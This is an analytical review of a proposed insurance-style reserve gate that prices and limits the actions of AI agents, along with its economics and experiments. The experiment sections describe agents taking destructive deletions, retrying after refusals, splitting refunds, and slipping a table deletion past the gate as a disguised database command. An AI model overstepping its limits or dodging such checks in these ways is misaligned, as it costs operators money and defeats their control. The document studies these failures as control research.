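The insurance counterpart is the related-party rule, under which an insurer treats companies with the same owner as one risk. Chen assumes in the proof that the contract can always identify common control, but identifying it is the hard part in practice. Setting up a company takes time and usually leaves a record of who owns it, but an operator can open a new agent session in a second.

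An insurer that combines the accounts at the end of the month can recover the missing charge, but by then it is too late to stop the refunds. To stop them before they go out, the gate needs one live ledger for all the accounts.

### Requests the gate cannot read

People may take less care when someone else bears the cost, a problem insurers call *moral hazard*. Xu and colleagues warn that full cover can reduce what an agent's provider spends on safety, and that insured users may deploy agents where more is at stake. Suppose 100 spent on testing would prevent 300 of expected losses. A provider with full cover at a fixed premium saves 100 by skipping the tests. If the provider bears 40% of the losses, the tests save it 120, which is more than they cost.

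Chen identifies a form of moral hazard specific to agents. Some models write tool calls in a broken format, so the gate cannot price them. If the contract counts a broken request as a safe outcome with no charge, an unreliable model becomes cheaper to run. In Chen's model, the operator's expected gain per step is

$$(1-f)(V-\mu)-fC,$$

where $f$ is the share of requests that fail, $V$ the value of a successful step, $\mu$ its average charge and $C$ the cost of a failure to the operator's business. The gain rises with $f$ whenever $\mu$ is greater than $V+C$, so the operator prefers a model that fails.

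In the worked example, a successful step is worth $V$ = 1,350, a failure costs $C$ = 500 and the average reserve is about 7,131. An operator with a perfectly reliable model loses about 5,782 per step, while one whose model always fails loses only 500. Chen would send broken requests to a human and charge the operator a fee for each. A fee of about 5,282 removes the advantage of failing. The insurer may not know $V$ or $C$, but a fee equal to the average reserve is enough as long as $V+C$ is not negative.

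Chen's model that always fails is based on Kimi-K2.5, whose requests were invalid in all six runs of an early test. In the larger test from the previous section, Kimi-K2.5 failed about 36% of the time. At that rate, an operator that pays no fee loses about 3,900 per step, still less than it would lose with a reliable model. The lower failure rate changes the size of the advantage, but the argument still holds because the fee needed to remove the incentive is the same at any failure rate.

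A more serious problem is that the honest operator loses 5,782 per step. It would do better not to use the agent, unless going without one cost more. The loss is this large because the calculation treats the whole reserve as money the operator pays, rather than as a deduction from a counter.

If the operator paid 1,350 per step, the full cost of a wrongly deleted table in Chen's tests, the reliable model would break even and the broken one would still lose 500. If the operator had to hold 7,131 as capital for a year at a cost of 6%, it would pay 428 and gain 922 from a successful step. It would not want a model that fails in either case. The incentive to prefer a failing model comes from charging a cautious reserve as a price, which the van insurer does not do. It charges 225 per van rather than the most an accident could cost.

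### Declaring the wrong model

When customers know their own risk better than the insurer does, charging everyone the same price drives away low-risk customers, who would pay too much for their risk. Insurers call this *adverse selection*. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, low-risk customers left a pool with a single price, and the price rose towards the cost of covering the financial users who remained.

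Chen's contract charges more for less reliable models, which reduces this problem but gives operators a reason to lie about which model they use. The insurance counterpart is *misrepresentation*, a false statement that a customer makes to get cover or a lower premium. In Chen's example, $1,000 of refunds costs an operator $500 with a reliable model and $700 with a less reliable one, so declaring the wrong model saves $200. To remove the incentive, the expected penalty has to be at least as large as the gain:

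$$\text{penalty}\ge\frac{\text{gain from lying}}{\text{chance of detection}}.$$

In Chen's example, misreporting gains $200 and has a 30% chance of being detected, so the penalty has to be about $667. A gain of 1,000 and a 5% chance of detection would require a penalty of 20,000. The gain has to include any saving on the premium. If declaring the reliable model also cut Chen's premium by $100, the gain would be $300 and the penalty would have to be $1,000.

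Chen detects lies by comparing the agent's rates of failed requests and attempted destructive actions with those expected of the declared model. The proof assumes that this check never flags an honest operator. If it instead flags 1% of honest operators and 5% of dishonest ones, lying raises the chance of a penalty by only four percentage points. The penalty then has to be 25,000 to deter lying, and honest operators pay 250 on average. If the check flagged both groups equally often, no penalty would deter lying.

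False alarms are a concern, at least for methods that try to identify a model from its text. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes how honest providers also change a model's outputs, for example through sampling settings and default system prompts, which makes a swapped model hard to detect.

An operator may declare the wrong model without knowing it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that covertly run a different model from the one they bill for, to save money or balance load. A penalty would then fall on an operator that believed its declaration was true. Hardware that proves which model is running could help, but only if providers adopt it.

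The threat of a refused claim also deters lies. Insurers can often refuse to pay if the customer gave false information that affected the price, and they have good reason to investigate large claims. If an operator saves 1,000 by lying but has a 5% chance of a 100,000 loss that the insurer will then refuse to cover, it gives up 5,000 of expected cover. The insurer doesn't need to collect a penalty of 20,000 from a firm that may not have the money. But refusing the claim may leave an injured third party unpaid.

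### Premiums that both sides would accept

Chen also asks whether honest operators would buy such a contract and whether the insurer could afford to offer it. Let $S$ be how much better off the operator is with the contract than without it, before any premium, and let $D$ be the expected tolls minus the insurer's costs. Chen proposes the premium

$$P=\alpha S-\beta D,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine who gets the benefit. For $S=300$ and $D=200$, Chen's three main versions work out as follows:

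| Version | Premium | Operator gains | Insurer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=1,\ \beta=0$ | 300 | 0 | 500 |
| $\alpha=0,\ \beta=1$ | −200 | 500 | 0 |
| $\alpha=1,\ \beta=1$ | 100 | 200 | 300 |

The two gains always add up to 500, so the premium only affects how that benefit is divided. Chen assumes that neither $S$ nor $D$ is negative. The worked case of the broken requests violates this assumption unless going without the agent would cost the operator at least 5,782 per step. A reserve that covers losses with high probability does not guarantee that $D$ is positive, because the rare losses above the reserve may be enormous. Chen suggests an extra loading, a cap or reinsurance to cover them.

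The formula also requires the insurer to know what the contract is worth to the operator. In Chen's set-up, that value depends only on which model the operator uses, but a bank and a hobbyist may value the same model very differently. A premium equal to the average benefit would drive away every operator whose benefit is below average.

An operator could also exploit a negative premium by signing the contract, collecting its 200 and never running the agent. Chen does not include this among the five tactics, but notes that many real contracts would not allow a negative premium.

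Chen names a sixth tactic that the proofs don't cover. An operator that chooses the past cases used to set the safety margin could pick easy ones, and the gate would set reserves that are too small. The likely defence is for the contract to fix a separate set of cases that the operator does not choose.

### An agent that does not pay

Premiums, fees and penalties influence an operator because it wants to keep its money. The agent does not pay them, so it may pursue its task whatever the price unless its training or instructions make it consider cost. For example, an agent that cannot issue a $500 refund may try to issue ten coupons because the customer still wants the money, not to lower a charge.

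The running total for each boundary works in both cases, because the gate enforces it whatever the reason for the split. The penalty for declaring the wrong model affects only the operator, so it can change which model the operator installs but not how that model behaves during a task.

An operator could pass the incentive on by telling the agent what each action costs. *AllocBench* (2026) suggests this would work only sometimes. It tested whether a higher price would make a model wait before paying to build a tool. In one version of the task, the model committed to building at the first opportunity in 14–35% of cases when building was free and in 1–6% when the price was high. In another version, where the model also had to write the code, it committed at the first opportunity in 85–100% of cases, whatever the price.

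Research on budgets for agents is also at an early stage. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), from November, reports a randomised, placebo-controlled experiment, which it describes as probably the first, on how enforcing a budget and disclosing it affect coding agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) lists moral hazard and adverse selection among the agents themselves as open research questions.

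It is also unclear how strongly operators respond to premiums. Premiums alone did not reduce large losses in the study by Xu and colleagues, but customers in that study could not switch to a safer model or remove a permission when the premium rose. Chen instead assumes that operators always choose the most profitable option. Real operators probably fall somewhere in between, and neither study observed them.

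If the reserves are large enough, the bound on total loss holds even when the agent ignores prices, though its work may suffer. With a budget of 1,000, it might spend 900 on a minor convenience and then be unable to make an urgent correction that costs 400. An agent that responds to prices might save enough for the correction, but it would also have a reason to look for actions that the contract underprices.

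Good incentives for the operator do not protect the agent from other people. Chen writes that "strategy-proofness is not safety" and gives the example of malicious users who manipulate the agent. An operator may declare its model honestly and pay every toll, but a stranger could still persuade its agent to issue refunds.

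## Experiments on how much autonomy a reserve releases

An operator choosing a reserve budget needs to know how much work the agent can do within it. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen measured this by replaying recorded requests through the gate in four environments, then ran three language models live with the gate in place.

### How the gate handles a request

Suppose an agent with a budget of 6,500 asks to delete a database table. Chen's gate handles the request in three steps:

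1. *Quote.* The gate puts the request into a standard form, looks up the safe default and calculates the reserve, which is about 6,359. Neither the database nor the budget changes at this point.
2. *Bind.* The reserve fits, so the gate deducts it and issues a signed permit for this one deletion. If the reserve didn't fit, the gate would log the proposed deletion instead, or call a human.
3. *Commit.* The program that runs commands checks that the permit still matches the state of the database, then deletes the table.

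The gate must treat the same request the same way every time, or nobody could tell the effect of a larger budget from noise in the replays. It therefore rounds numbers to six decimal places, derives its random numbers from the request and the state of the database, and never reads the clock. Chen tested these parts separately but left a byte-for-byte check of complete replays for later.

### The authority frontier

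The *authority frontier* shows what share of an agent's consequential actions the gate allows at each budget $B$:

$$\rho(B)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{action } t \text{ runs}\}}{\sum_t w_t}\right].$$

The sums cover the priced actions in a run. The weight $w_t$ reflects how much authority an action carries. For refunds and bookings, it depends on the action's class and the amount at stake. Every weight is 1 where Chen only counts actions.

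Suppose an agent proposes three equally weighted actions with reserves of 600, 300 and 100, in that order. With a budget of 500, the gate blocks the first and allows the other two, so it releases 67% of the authority. With a budget of 600, the first action uses the whole budget and the other two are blocked, so the gate releases 33%. A larger budget can therefore release less authority in a single run, although Chen's curves, which average over many runs, rise with the budget.

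Chen summarises each curve by the smallest budget that releases 50% of the authority. This number describes only permission, not whether the agent finished its task, and a harmful deletion counts as much as a harmless one.

### Four environments and a 22-fold spread

For the database tests, Chen recorded gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 working without a gate. Each model did four jobs, such as clearing out stale data, 30 times each, for a total of 360 runs. The refund environment is a simulator with five scenarios, ranging from a goodwill coupon to an account deletion. The other two environments use published recordings of GPT-4o serving simulated customers in τ-bench, a public benchmark for agents that use tools. Chen took 30 retail and 30 airline recordings. The gate set a reserve for 43 of the 212 tool calls in the retail recordings and 48 of the 181 in the airline ones.

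| Environment | Average reserve for a whole run | Budget for 50% | Budget for 75% | Budget for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund simulator | 520 | 289 | 651 | 867 |
| Retail recordings | 400 | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
| Airline recordings | 1,032 | 1,014 | 2,150 | Not reached |
| Database | 9,602 | 6,457 | Not reached | Not reached |

The budget for 50% is 22 times as large for the database as for the refund simulator. Chen attributes the order of the environments to how irreversible the most serious actions are in each. That is plausible, but the order also partly reflects the reserves Chen set. Dividing each budget by the average reserve for a whole run gives results that range only from 0.56 to 1.44. Chen's separate stress tests use a reserve of 1,000 instead of 6,359 for deleting a table. Using that reserve in the database environment would shrink the spread in budgets to roughly three-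 or fourfold.

The 50% figures are also less exact than they look. The refund simulator released 40% of authority at a budget of 200 and 63% at 400. A straight line between those points crosses 50% at about 287, so Chen's 289 is probably an interpolation. Because reserves come in discrete amounts, actually setting the budget to 289 might release noticeably more or less than half of authority.

For the database, Chen writes that releasing 50% of the authority takes a budget above 8,000, the largest tested, but the table gives 6,457. The table must be right, because Chen also reports that the gate released 55% of the authority at 8,000.

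### One database action or none

The database results show most clearly how the gate behaves:

| Budget | Mean loss per run | Runs with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
| 5,750 | $153.3 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $226.7 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $946.7 | 53.3% |
| 8,000 | $947.5 | 53.3% |

The gate allowed no priced action at any budget up to 5,500, which is why losses were zero at the low end. Every priced action in these runs therefore had a reserve above 5,500, so a budget of 8,000 could cover one such action but not two. In effect, raising the budget switched the gate from allowing no priced actions to allowing one. Slightly above 5,500 it allowed one change to existing data, and by 6,500 it allowed one deletion.

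Nearly all the loss comes from the $1,350 that Chen chose as the loss for each destructive action. Between budgets of 6,250 and 6,500, the mean loss rises by $720, the amount it would rise if 53.3% of runs each lost $1,350. A smaller set of runs in Chen's later paper has the same pattern. Without a gate, gpt-4.1-mini averaged 0.8 destructive actions and a loss of $1,080 per run, which equals 0.8 × $1,350.

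Chen says the curve saturates at a budget of 8,000, with essentially the same loss as when the agents run without a gate. The curve is flat between 6,500 and 8,000, but the gate was still refusing 45% of the authority. Loss would probably rise again somewhere above 11,000, where a budget could first cover two actions.

Chen's claim that the gated loss matches the ungated loss doesn't hold either. Without a gate, gpt-5.4-mini caused the largest average loss per run, $1,225.8, while DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged $1,012.5 and gpt-4.1-mini $987.5. Each model had 120 runs, so the overall mean is about $1,075. This is outside Chen's 95% confidence interval for the gated loss at a budget of 6,500, which is $894.4 to $995.7. At a budget of 8,000, the gated loss is about 12% below the ungated loss, presumably because the gate refused second actions. So the gate did slightly better at this budget than Chen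 claims, but most of the loss still occurred.

### Refunds show a more gradual trade-off

The refund simulator gives the best evidence that the gate can do more than switch authority on and off:

| Budget | Authority released | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

An operator could use these figures to choose a budget. Raising the budget from 200 to 400 releases another 23% of the authority and adds $10 of loss, while raising it from 700 to 1,000 releases the same additional share but adds $155.

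Chen compared the gate with a fixed cap on individual actions. The cap released 75% of the authority with a loss of $287, while the gate, at a budget of 700, released slightly more with about half the loss. This is Chen's strongest evidence for using a budget instead of a simpler rule, but it comes from five invented scenarios and one cap. A better-chosen cap might have narrowed the difference.

The loss is lowest at the smallest budgets, even though the simulator counts wrongly denied requests as losses. In these scenarios, the losses from wrong denials must be small compared with those from wrong approvals. An operator who only minimised loss would therefore let the agent do very little. To justify a larger budget, the operator has to put a value on the work the agent does, which the simulator doesn't measure.

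The retail curve also rises gradually, from 26% at a budget of 250 to 88% at 1,000 and 100% at 1,500. The airline curve rises more abruptly. The gate released only 4% of the authority at a budget of 500 but 50% at 1,000, mainly because flight reservations came within budget between 500 and 750.

Neither set of recordings tests whether the reserves fit real losses. Chen derived the loss figures from the reserves and did not rerun the conversations to see how the agent or the customer would have responded to a refusal.

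### Three models under a live gate

In the live tests, the models could respond to refusals. Chen gave the three database models two tasks: retiring a table that looked unused but was still needed, and cleaning up rows marked as stale. Deleting the table cost $1,350, and deleting the wrong rows cost $700. Each model did each task with no gate and with two versions of the gate, each tested at budgets of 500 and 6,500. One version replaced refused actions with their safe defaults, while the other sent the most serious ones to a human. Each combination was repeated five times, for a total of 150 runs.

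With the first version and a budget of 500, the gate prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs. Chen presents this as the gate working on every replication. But deleting a table needed a reserve of about 6,359 and cleaning up the rows needed about 5,750, so a budget of 500 could not have allowed either. The runs show that the software enforced its rule and that the models, which had no database passwords, did not bypass it, but they do not show whether the reserves were the right size. Chen's count includes one run in which a call to the model failed.

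The models differed in how often they asked again after a refusal. The table gives the average number of further priced requests per run:

| Model | Retiring the table | Cleaning up rows |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The models' order reverses between the tasks, so Chen doesn't rank them by persistence. Each entry averages five runs, so 1.0 and 2.0 mean totals of five and ten requests. An operator would need many more runs before charging a higher premium for one model's persistence.

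The version that called a human did so 1.8 to 3.0 times per run on the table task, depending on the model, and never on the row task. The gate classes row deletion as a reversible change, so after a refusal it only records what would have changed. It would not have alerted a reviewer to any attempt to delete the rows, even though deleting the wrong ones cost $700.

Raising the budget to 6,500 gave the models enough to delete the table. Both GPT models deleted it in all five runs, but DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in only two, and its mean loss was $540. Chen concludes that the contract permits an action, but whether the action happens depends on the model.

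That conclusion is reasonable in general, but these runs are weak evidence for it. If the three runs without a deletion were spread at random among the 15, all three would come from the same model about 7% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 also does not look like the more cautious model, because it caused the full $1,350 loss in all five runs without a gate, and its mean loss in the larger set of recordings was slightly higher than gpt-4.1-mini's.

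The budget figures suggest another explanation. DeepSeek-V3.1 used 5,592 on average, which implies about 5,050 in each of the three runs without a deletion. In those runs it had probably taken some other priced action, leaving about 1,450, too little to cover a deletion. Chen reports that the model did not propose a deletion in those runs, but the gate might not have allowed one.

Two of the three models are "mini" versions, and newer models now outperform all three. Chen left out larger models to keep costs comparable and avoid creating a leaderboard. The result at a budget of 500 should hold for any model that cannot bypass the gate, because it follows from the arithmetic. The retry counts probably won't carry over, since a more capable model may think of more alternatives after a refusal.

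### Disguised commands

Chen also tested whether putting the same action in a different form could lower its reserve. Apart from the refund-splitting test, the most serious failure involved a general tool that sends commands to a database as text. The gate classed a command to delete a table as an ordinary external commitment and set a reserve of 230 instead of 1,000. The budget was 500, so the deletion went through.

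Chen fixed this by using a list of patterns to identify such commands and assign them to the right class before the gate prices them. The list covers only the patterns in the test, and the same command can be written many ways in a database language. A cautious operator would probably not give the agent the general tool.

The gate handled three other disguises correctly. Renaming a permanent account deletion as "archiving" did not reduce its reserve. When an agent browsed records before choosing a more valuable one to change, the reserve rose from 125 to 175, which exceeded the budget of 150. Reordering a bundle of actions left its total reserve at 1,000.

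### What recorded runs can't show

The replays are limited because an agent in a recording can't react to a refusal. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that when blocking changes what an agent proposes next, we can't always determine the true trade-off between safety and useful work from recordings made without a gate.

The problem also applies to Chen's experiments, which Ray doesn't discuss. Suppose a recorded agent deletes a table and stops. When Chen replays the run with a budget of 6,250, the gate blocks the deletion, the recording ends and the loss is zero. A live agent might respond by deleting the table's rows instead. That needs a reserve of about 5,750, so the gate would allow it, and the rows could be valuable. The true loss at this budget could therefore be higher than the replay suggests, or lower if being blocked made the agent reconsider.

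Ray also judges a gate by two error rates, the share of harmful actions it lets through and the share of harmless ones it blocks. The authority frontier counts both kinds of action together. If deleting either of two tables requires a reserve of 6,359 and only one table is still in use, the gate treats the two deletions alike, and allowing the harmless one adds no more to the frontier than allowing the harmful one. Ray points out that a statistically calibrated gate may meet its safety guarantee by blocking everything, so the guarantee alone is little evidence that the gate is useful.

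*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) reports a similar curve for groups of models that either answer a question or defer. It also gives the accuracy of the answers, so an operator can judge both how much the system does and how well. At its strictest setting on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic questions, the system answered 32.8% of the questions and got 97.9% of those right. The wrong answers used only about 4% of the permitted error, so this system was very cautious too.

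### A bound that the tests could not break

Chen guarantees that total loss stays within the budget with high probability. The database experiments could hardly have contradicted this, because the gate can allow a deletion only if the budget is at least 6,359, and a wrong deletion costs $1,350. Even if the correct reserve had been a quarter as large, no single deletion could have exceeded the budget.

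This caution blocks some actions whose losses the operator could bear. An operator who can bear a loss of 6,500 could absorb four wrong deletions, but a budget of 6,500 allows only one deletion, whether right or wrong. In the refund simulator, the gate allowed everything at a budget of 1,000, far above the mean loss of $302.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) tested a related scheme more severely in *The Irreversibility Budget*. They simulated 50 purchasing agents whose owner could tolerate $250,000 of exposure on orders that the agents could not fully undo. Their gate charged each order 52% of its value, about twice the average loss of 25%. With a budget equal to the owner's tolerance, exposure stayed within the limit in all 300 runs and averaged about 48% of it. They then raised the budget to find out when the protection would fail, a kind of test that Chen does not report. The risk of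 exceeding the limit grew once the budget passed 1.5 times the tolerance.

The same paper comes closest to an outside critique of Chen's gate. It describes the gate as covering a single run, without a running balance across agents. Chen's ledger does let agents within the same underwriting boundary share a budget, so the description is only partly fair to the design, but it fits the database experiments, where each run had its own budget. An operator who gave each of the 360 runs a budget of 6,500 would have authorised 2.34 million in total, and the mean loss of $946.7 would have added up to about $341,000.

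In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, agents with only individual limits exceeded the owner's tolerance in every run, by a factor of 2.4 on average and 48 with 1,000 agents. Those limits were caps on each order and on how often an agent could buy, so the result does not measure how Chen's gate would have performed.

No independent group appears to have repeated Chen's experiments. Xu and colleagues cite the gate as related work, and *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to AI agents, lists Chen's foundations paper among its references. A useful replication would let the agents respond to refusals. It would also draw losses from a wide range and set reserves close enough to the largest losses that some reserves could fail.

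## Thin records, changing models and losses that strike together

Chen had to choose the sizes of the losses in these experiments because hardly any real losses caused by agents are on record. A van insurer, by contrast, has years of claims from thousands of similar vans, and next year's vans will be much like this year's. It eventually learns what nearly every accident cost, and an accident to one van rarely causes accidents to others. Actuarial estimates are trustworthy largely because of these conditions, which often don't hold for agents.

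### How much a firm's own record counts

A firm whose agents have caused few losses may be careful or merely lucky. Insurers allow for both with *credibility*, the weight $Z$ they give to a client's own record. The remaining weight goes to the average for the client's class:

$$\text{estimate}=Z\times\text{own rate}+(1-Z)\times\text{class rate},\qquad Z=\frac{n}{n+K}.$$

Here $n$ is the amount of experience in the client's record, and $K$ is a constant that the insurer estimates from all its clients. $K$ is larger when individual records are noisier, and smaller when clients differ more in their true risk.

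Suppose agents in a class of similar firms cause losses equal to 2% of the value of their work, while one firm's losses over 500 episodes come to 0.5%. With $K$ = 1,000, $Z$ is 500/1,500, or one third, and the firm's estimated loss rate is ⅓ × 0.5% + ⅔ × 2% = 1.5%. After 9,000 episodes at the same 0.5% rate, $Z$ would be 0.9 and the estimate 0.65%.

Then the provider replaces the model. The 500 episodes came from the old one. If the insurer ignores them, $n$ drops to zero and the estimate returns to 2%. If it counts each as half an episode, $n$ is 250 and the estimate is 1.7%. If the provider replaces the model after every 500 episodes and the insurer halves the count of all earlier episodes each time, $n$ never exceeds 500 + 250 + 125 + … = 1,000, so the firm's own record never gets more than half the weight, however long the firm has been a client.

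Keeping the old episodes at full weight can be worse. In *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, Morris (2026) calls old experience "actively harmful" when the risk has drifted, because it pulls the price towards a level that may be out of date. Morris's method uses the data to estimate both the credibility weight and how fast to discount older years. On the loss records of 96 US commercial motor insurers, it reduced prediction error by 25% compared with the standard formula. The best forecasts for large companies relied mainly on recent experience, while those for smaller companies needed an average over several years.

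$K$ would be hard to guess. Morris's estimates from the same data ranged from 577 for small companies to 51,360 for large ones, measured in units of premium. In the 500-episode example, a $K$ of 100 would give an estimate of 0.75%, and a $K$ of 10,000 would give 1.93%. An insurer of agents has no portfolio of past clients from which to estimate $K$.

The class rate can also become outdated. An insurer can reasonably charge the class rate for a new van with no record because the rest of the class consists of similar vans. But when a provider updates a widely used model, most agents in the class change on the same day. The 2% class rate then also describes the old model, and the insurer has no current rate to use instead.

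### What a clean record can show

Many firms will have no losses at all. If each of $n$ independent episodes has a chance $p$ of causing a loss, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 500 clean episodes, the 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. (The same calculation gives the 5,990 clean cases needed to test Chen's reserves.) As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of running that long without failure. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound.

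Whether 3/$n$ is good enough depends on the size of the loss. If an agent can lose at most $500 on a refund, 3,000 clean refunds bound the expected loss at $0.50 per refund, which many shops would accept. If the agent can cause a $10 million loss, the same record bounds the expected loss at only $10,000 per episode. Lowering that bound to $10 would take 3 million clean episodes, all with the same model and the same kind of work.

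Software engineers have known about this difficulty for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil aircraft. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they showed that a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing will survive another $t$ hours with probability

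$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. The observer would have to watch a billion hours of faultless operation, or about 114,000 years, to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing a fault may introduce a new one, and they see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. Updating a language model is usually a far bigger change than fixing a bug, so the case for restarting the failure-free record after an update is at least as strong.

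In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found the basic message of their earlier work still valid, but denied ever proposing a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so doubts about the test set-up had become more important. An operator can now run millions of refunds in a sandbox, but those runs are evidence about real refunds only if the simulated customers behave like real ones.

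Zhao and colleagues think prior knowledge can help make up for a short record, but they doubt that assessors can usually justify a complete probability distribution for the failure rate. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The method then considers every distribution consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

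This caution requires far more evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to claim a 99% chance that a program will handle its next 46 requests correctly. If the assessor initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 requests without a failure are enough. If the assessor keeps only that distribution's probabilities for three ranges of failure rate, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, and assumes the worst within each range, the number rises to 46,861. With one failure, the required totals are 9,229 and 52,320. For some other choices of range, no amount of later success can make up for a single failure.

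These results favour agents with simple safeguards. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. Chen's gate could be one such subsystem. An engineer might prove that it never lets reserves exceed the budget. If a separate mechanism also capped the loss from each action, the insurer would need to know much less about the model. But verifying the gate would not show that the reserves are large enough.

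The records also need enough detail to distinguish one kind of failure from another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies records that count a vehicle's failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers. Even an assessor who tries to use such records cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A log of an agent's failed tasks has the same defect if it doesn't separate refunds wrongly refused from refunds wrongly paid.

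### Losses that nobody has found yet

A record may be clean only because nobody has noticed the damage yet. Insurers reserve for undiscovered losses, but Chen's gate has no method for estimating them. Its unused reserves can cover some losses discovered late, but the amount left over does not depend on how many losses remain undiscovered.

Late discovery weakens a clean record in a way that is simple to calculate. If only a share $r$ of losses has come to light so far, the bound of 3/$n$ becomes

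$$p\approx\frac{3}{nr}.$$

For 500 recent episodes with $r$ = 20%, the bound is 3% instead of 0.6%.

An insurer could try to correct for this with the chain-ladder method. If people usually discover 20% of losses in the first month, the development factor is 5, and four known losses suggest a final total of 20. But a clean record gives an estimate of 5 × 0 = 0, even though some losses may still be undiscovered. Actuaries avoid this problem with the *Bornhuetter-Ferguson method*, which estimates undiscovered losses from an expected loss rate. If the insurer expects a loss in 1% of episodes, 500 episodes should produce five losses, four of them still undiscovered after the first month. The insurer needs a class rate for this calculation. It also needs the 20% figure, which it can learn only by following older episodes until their losses have emerged, and by then the provider may have replaced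 the model.

An operator also needs more money in reserve when losses are slow to appear. Suppose it gives its agent a new reserve budget of 10,000 each month, and losses can take three months to appear. At the end of any month, the operator may still face losses from actions taken in that month and the previous two, so it needs up to 30,000. An insurer would keep each period's reserve open until the claims from that period had settled.

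### Why pooling works, and when it stops working

Insurance works for vans because losses average out across many of them. Each van has a 5% chance of an accident costing 3,000, so its expected loss is 150, with a standard deviation of about 654, more than four times as large. The average loss across $N$ independent vans has a standard deviation of 654/√$N$, or about 21 for 1,000 vans. The insurer can therefore charge a little more than 150 per van and expect to cover its claims in most years.

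The calculation changes if a single cause can affect every policy. Xu and colleagues model this as a *common shock*, which occurs in a given period with probability $q$. Let the mean loss per policy be $\mu_0$ in an ordinary period and $\mu_1$ in a shock, with standard deviations $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$, and let losses be independent once we know which kind of period it is. The variance of the average loss then has two parts:

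$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y_N)=\frac{(1-q)\sigma_0^2+q\sigma_1^2}{N}+q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2.$$

The first part comes from chance variation among individual policies and shrinks as the pool grows. The second comes from not knowing whether the shock will happen. It doesn't contain $N$, so adding policies can't reduce it.

Suppose a shock has a 1% chance per year and raises the mean loss from 10 to 1,000. The overall mean is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9. The second part of the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 990² ≈ 9,703, which gives a standard deviation of about 98.5 per policy, five times the mean, however large the pool. The table compares this with a pool where each policy has the same overall chance of losing 1,000, but independently. (In the shock model, each policy has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 in an ordinary year and is certain to lose it in a shock.)

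| Policies in the pool | Standard deviation per policy, independent losses | Standard deviation per policy, common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139.7 | 139.7 |
| 100 | 14.0 | 99.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 98.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 98.5 |

An insurer can still offer this cover, but it has to hold far more capital. The 99.5% standard of Solvency II requires about 1,000 per policy, because the chance of a shock is 1% and the standard allows only a 0.5% chance of failure. At a 6% cost of capital, this adds about 59 to each premium, so clients pay about 79 for an expected loss of 19.9. If the chance of a shock were 0.4%, the standard would require only about 10 per policy, and the insurer would fail whenever a shock came.

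Nobody knows whether the right figure is 1% or 0.4%. If the most likely cause of a disaster is a faulty update, each update counts as one trial, even if a million episodes follow it. After 20 updates without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of disaster per update is about 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 updates without a disaster.

### Many firms, few models

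*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three model providers account for over 80% of agent deployments. An insurer with 10,000 clients could therefore receive claims from thousands of them because of a defect in one provider's model, even if the clients are in different industries.

Spreading clients evenly over several models helps if the models fail independently. With three models, the standard deviation in the example falls from 98.5 to about 57, and the capital the insurer needs falls from 1,000 to about 340 per policy. With ten models, the standard deviation is about 31. The benefit depends on the number of separate models, which does not grow when the insurer signs up more clients.

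Models from different companies may not fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini discuss critical systems that run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, so that one version might catch another's mistakes. In experiments, this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are difficult for everybody, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same could be true of language models, especially if they learned from similar text. They may also share cloud services and tools.

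Chen's bound on total loss holds even when actions fail together, but it applies to only one operator. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, and each has a 5% chance of losing more than its budget. If their failures are independent, about 50 operators will exceed their budgets, and almost never more than 75. If a single defect causes all the failures, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 will exceed their budgets at once. The bound holds for every operator in both cases, so the insurer can't use it to work out how much capital to hold.

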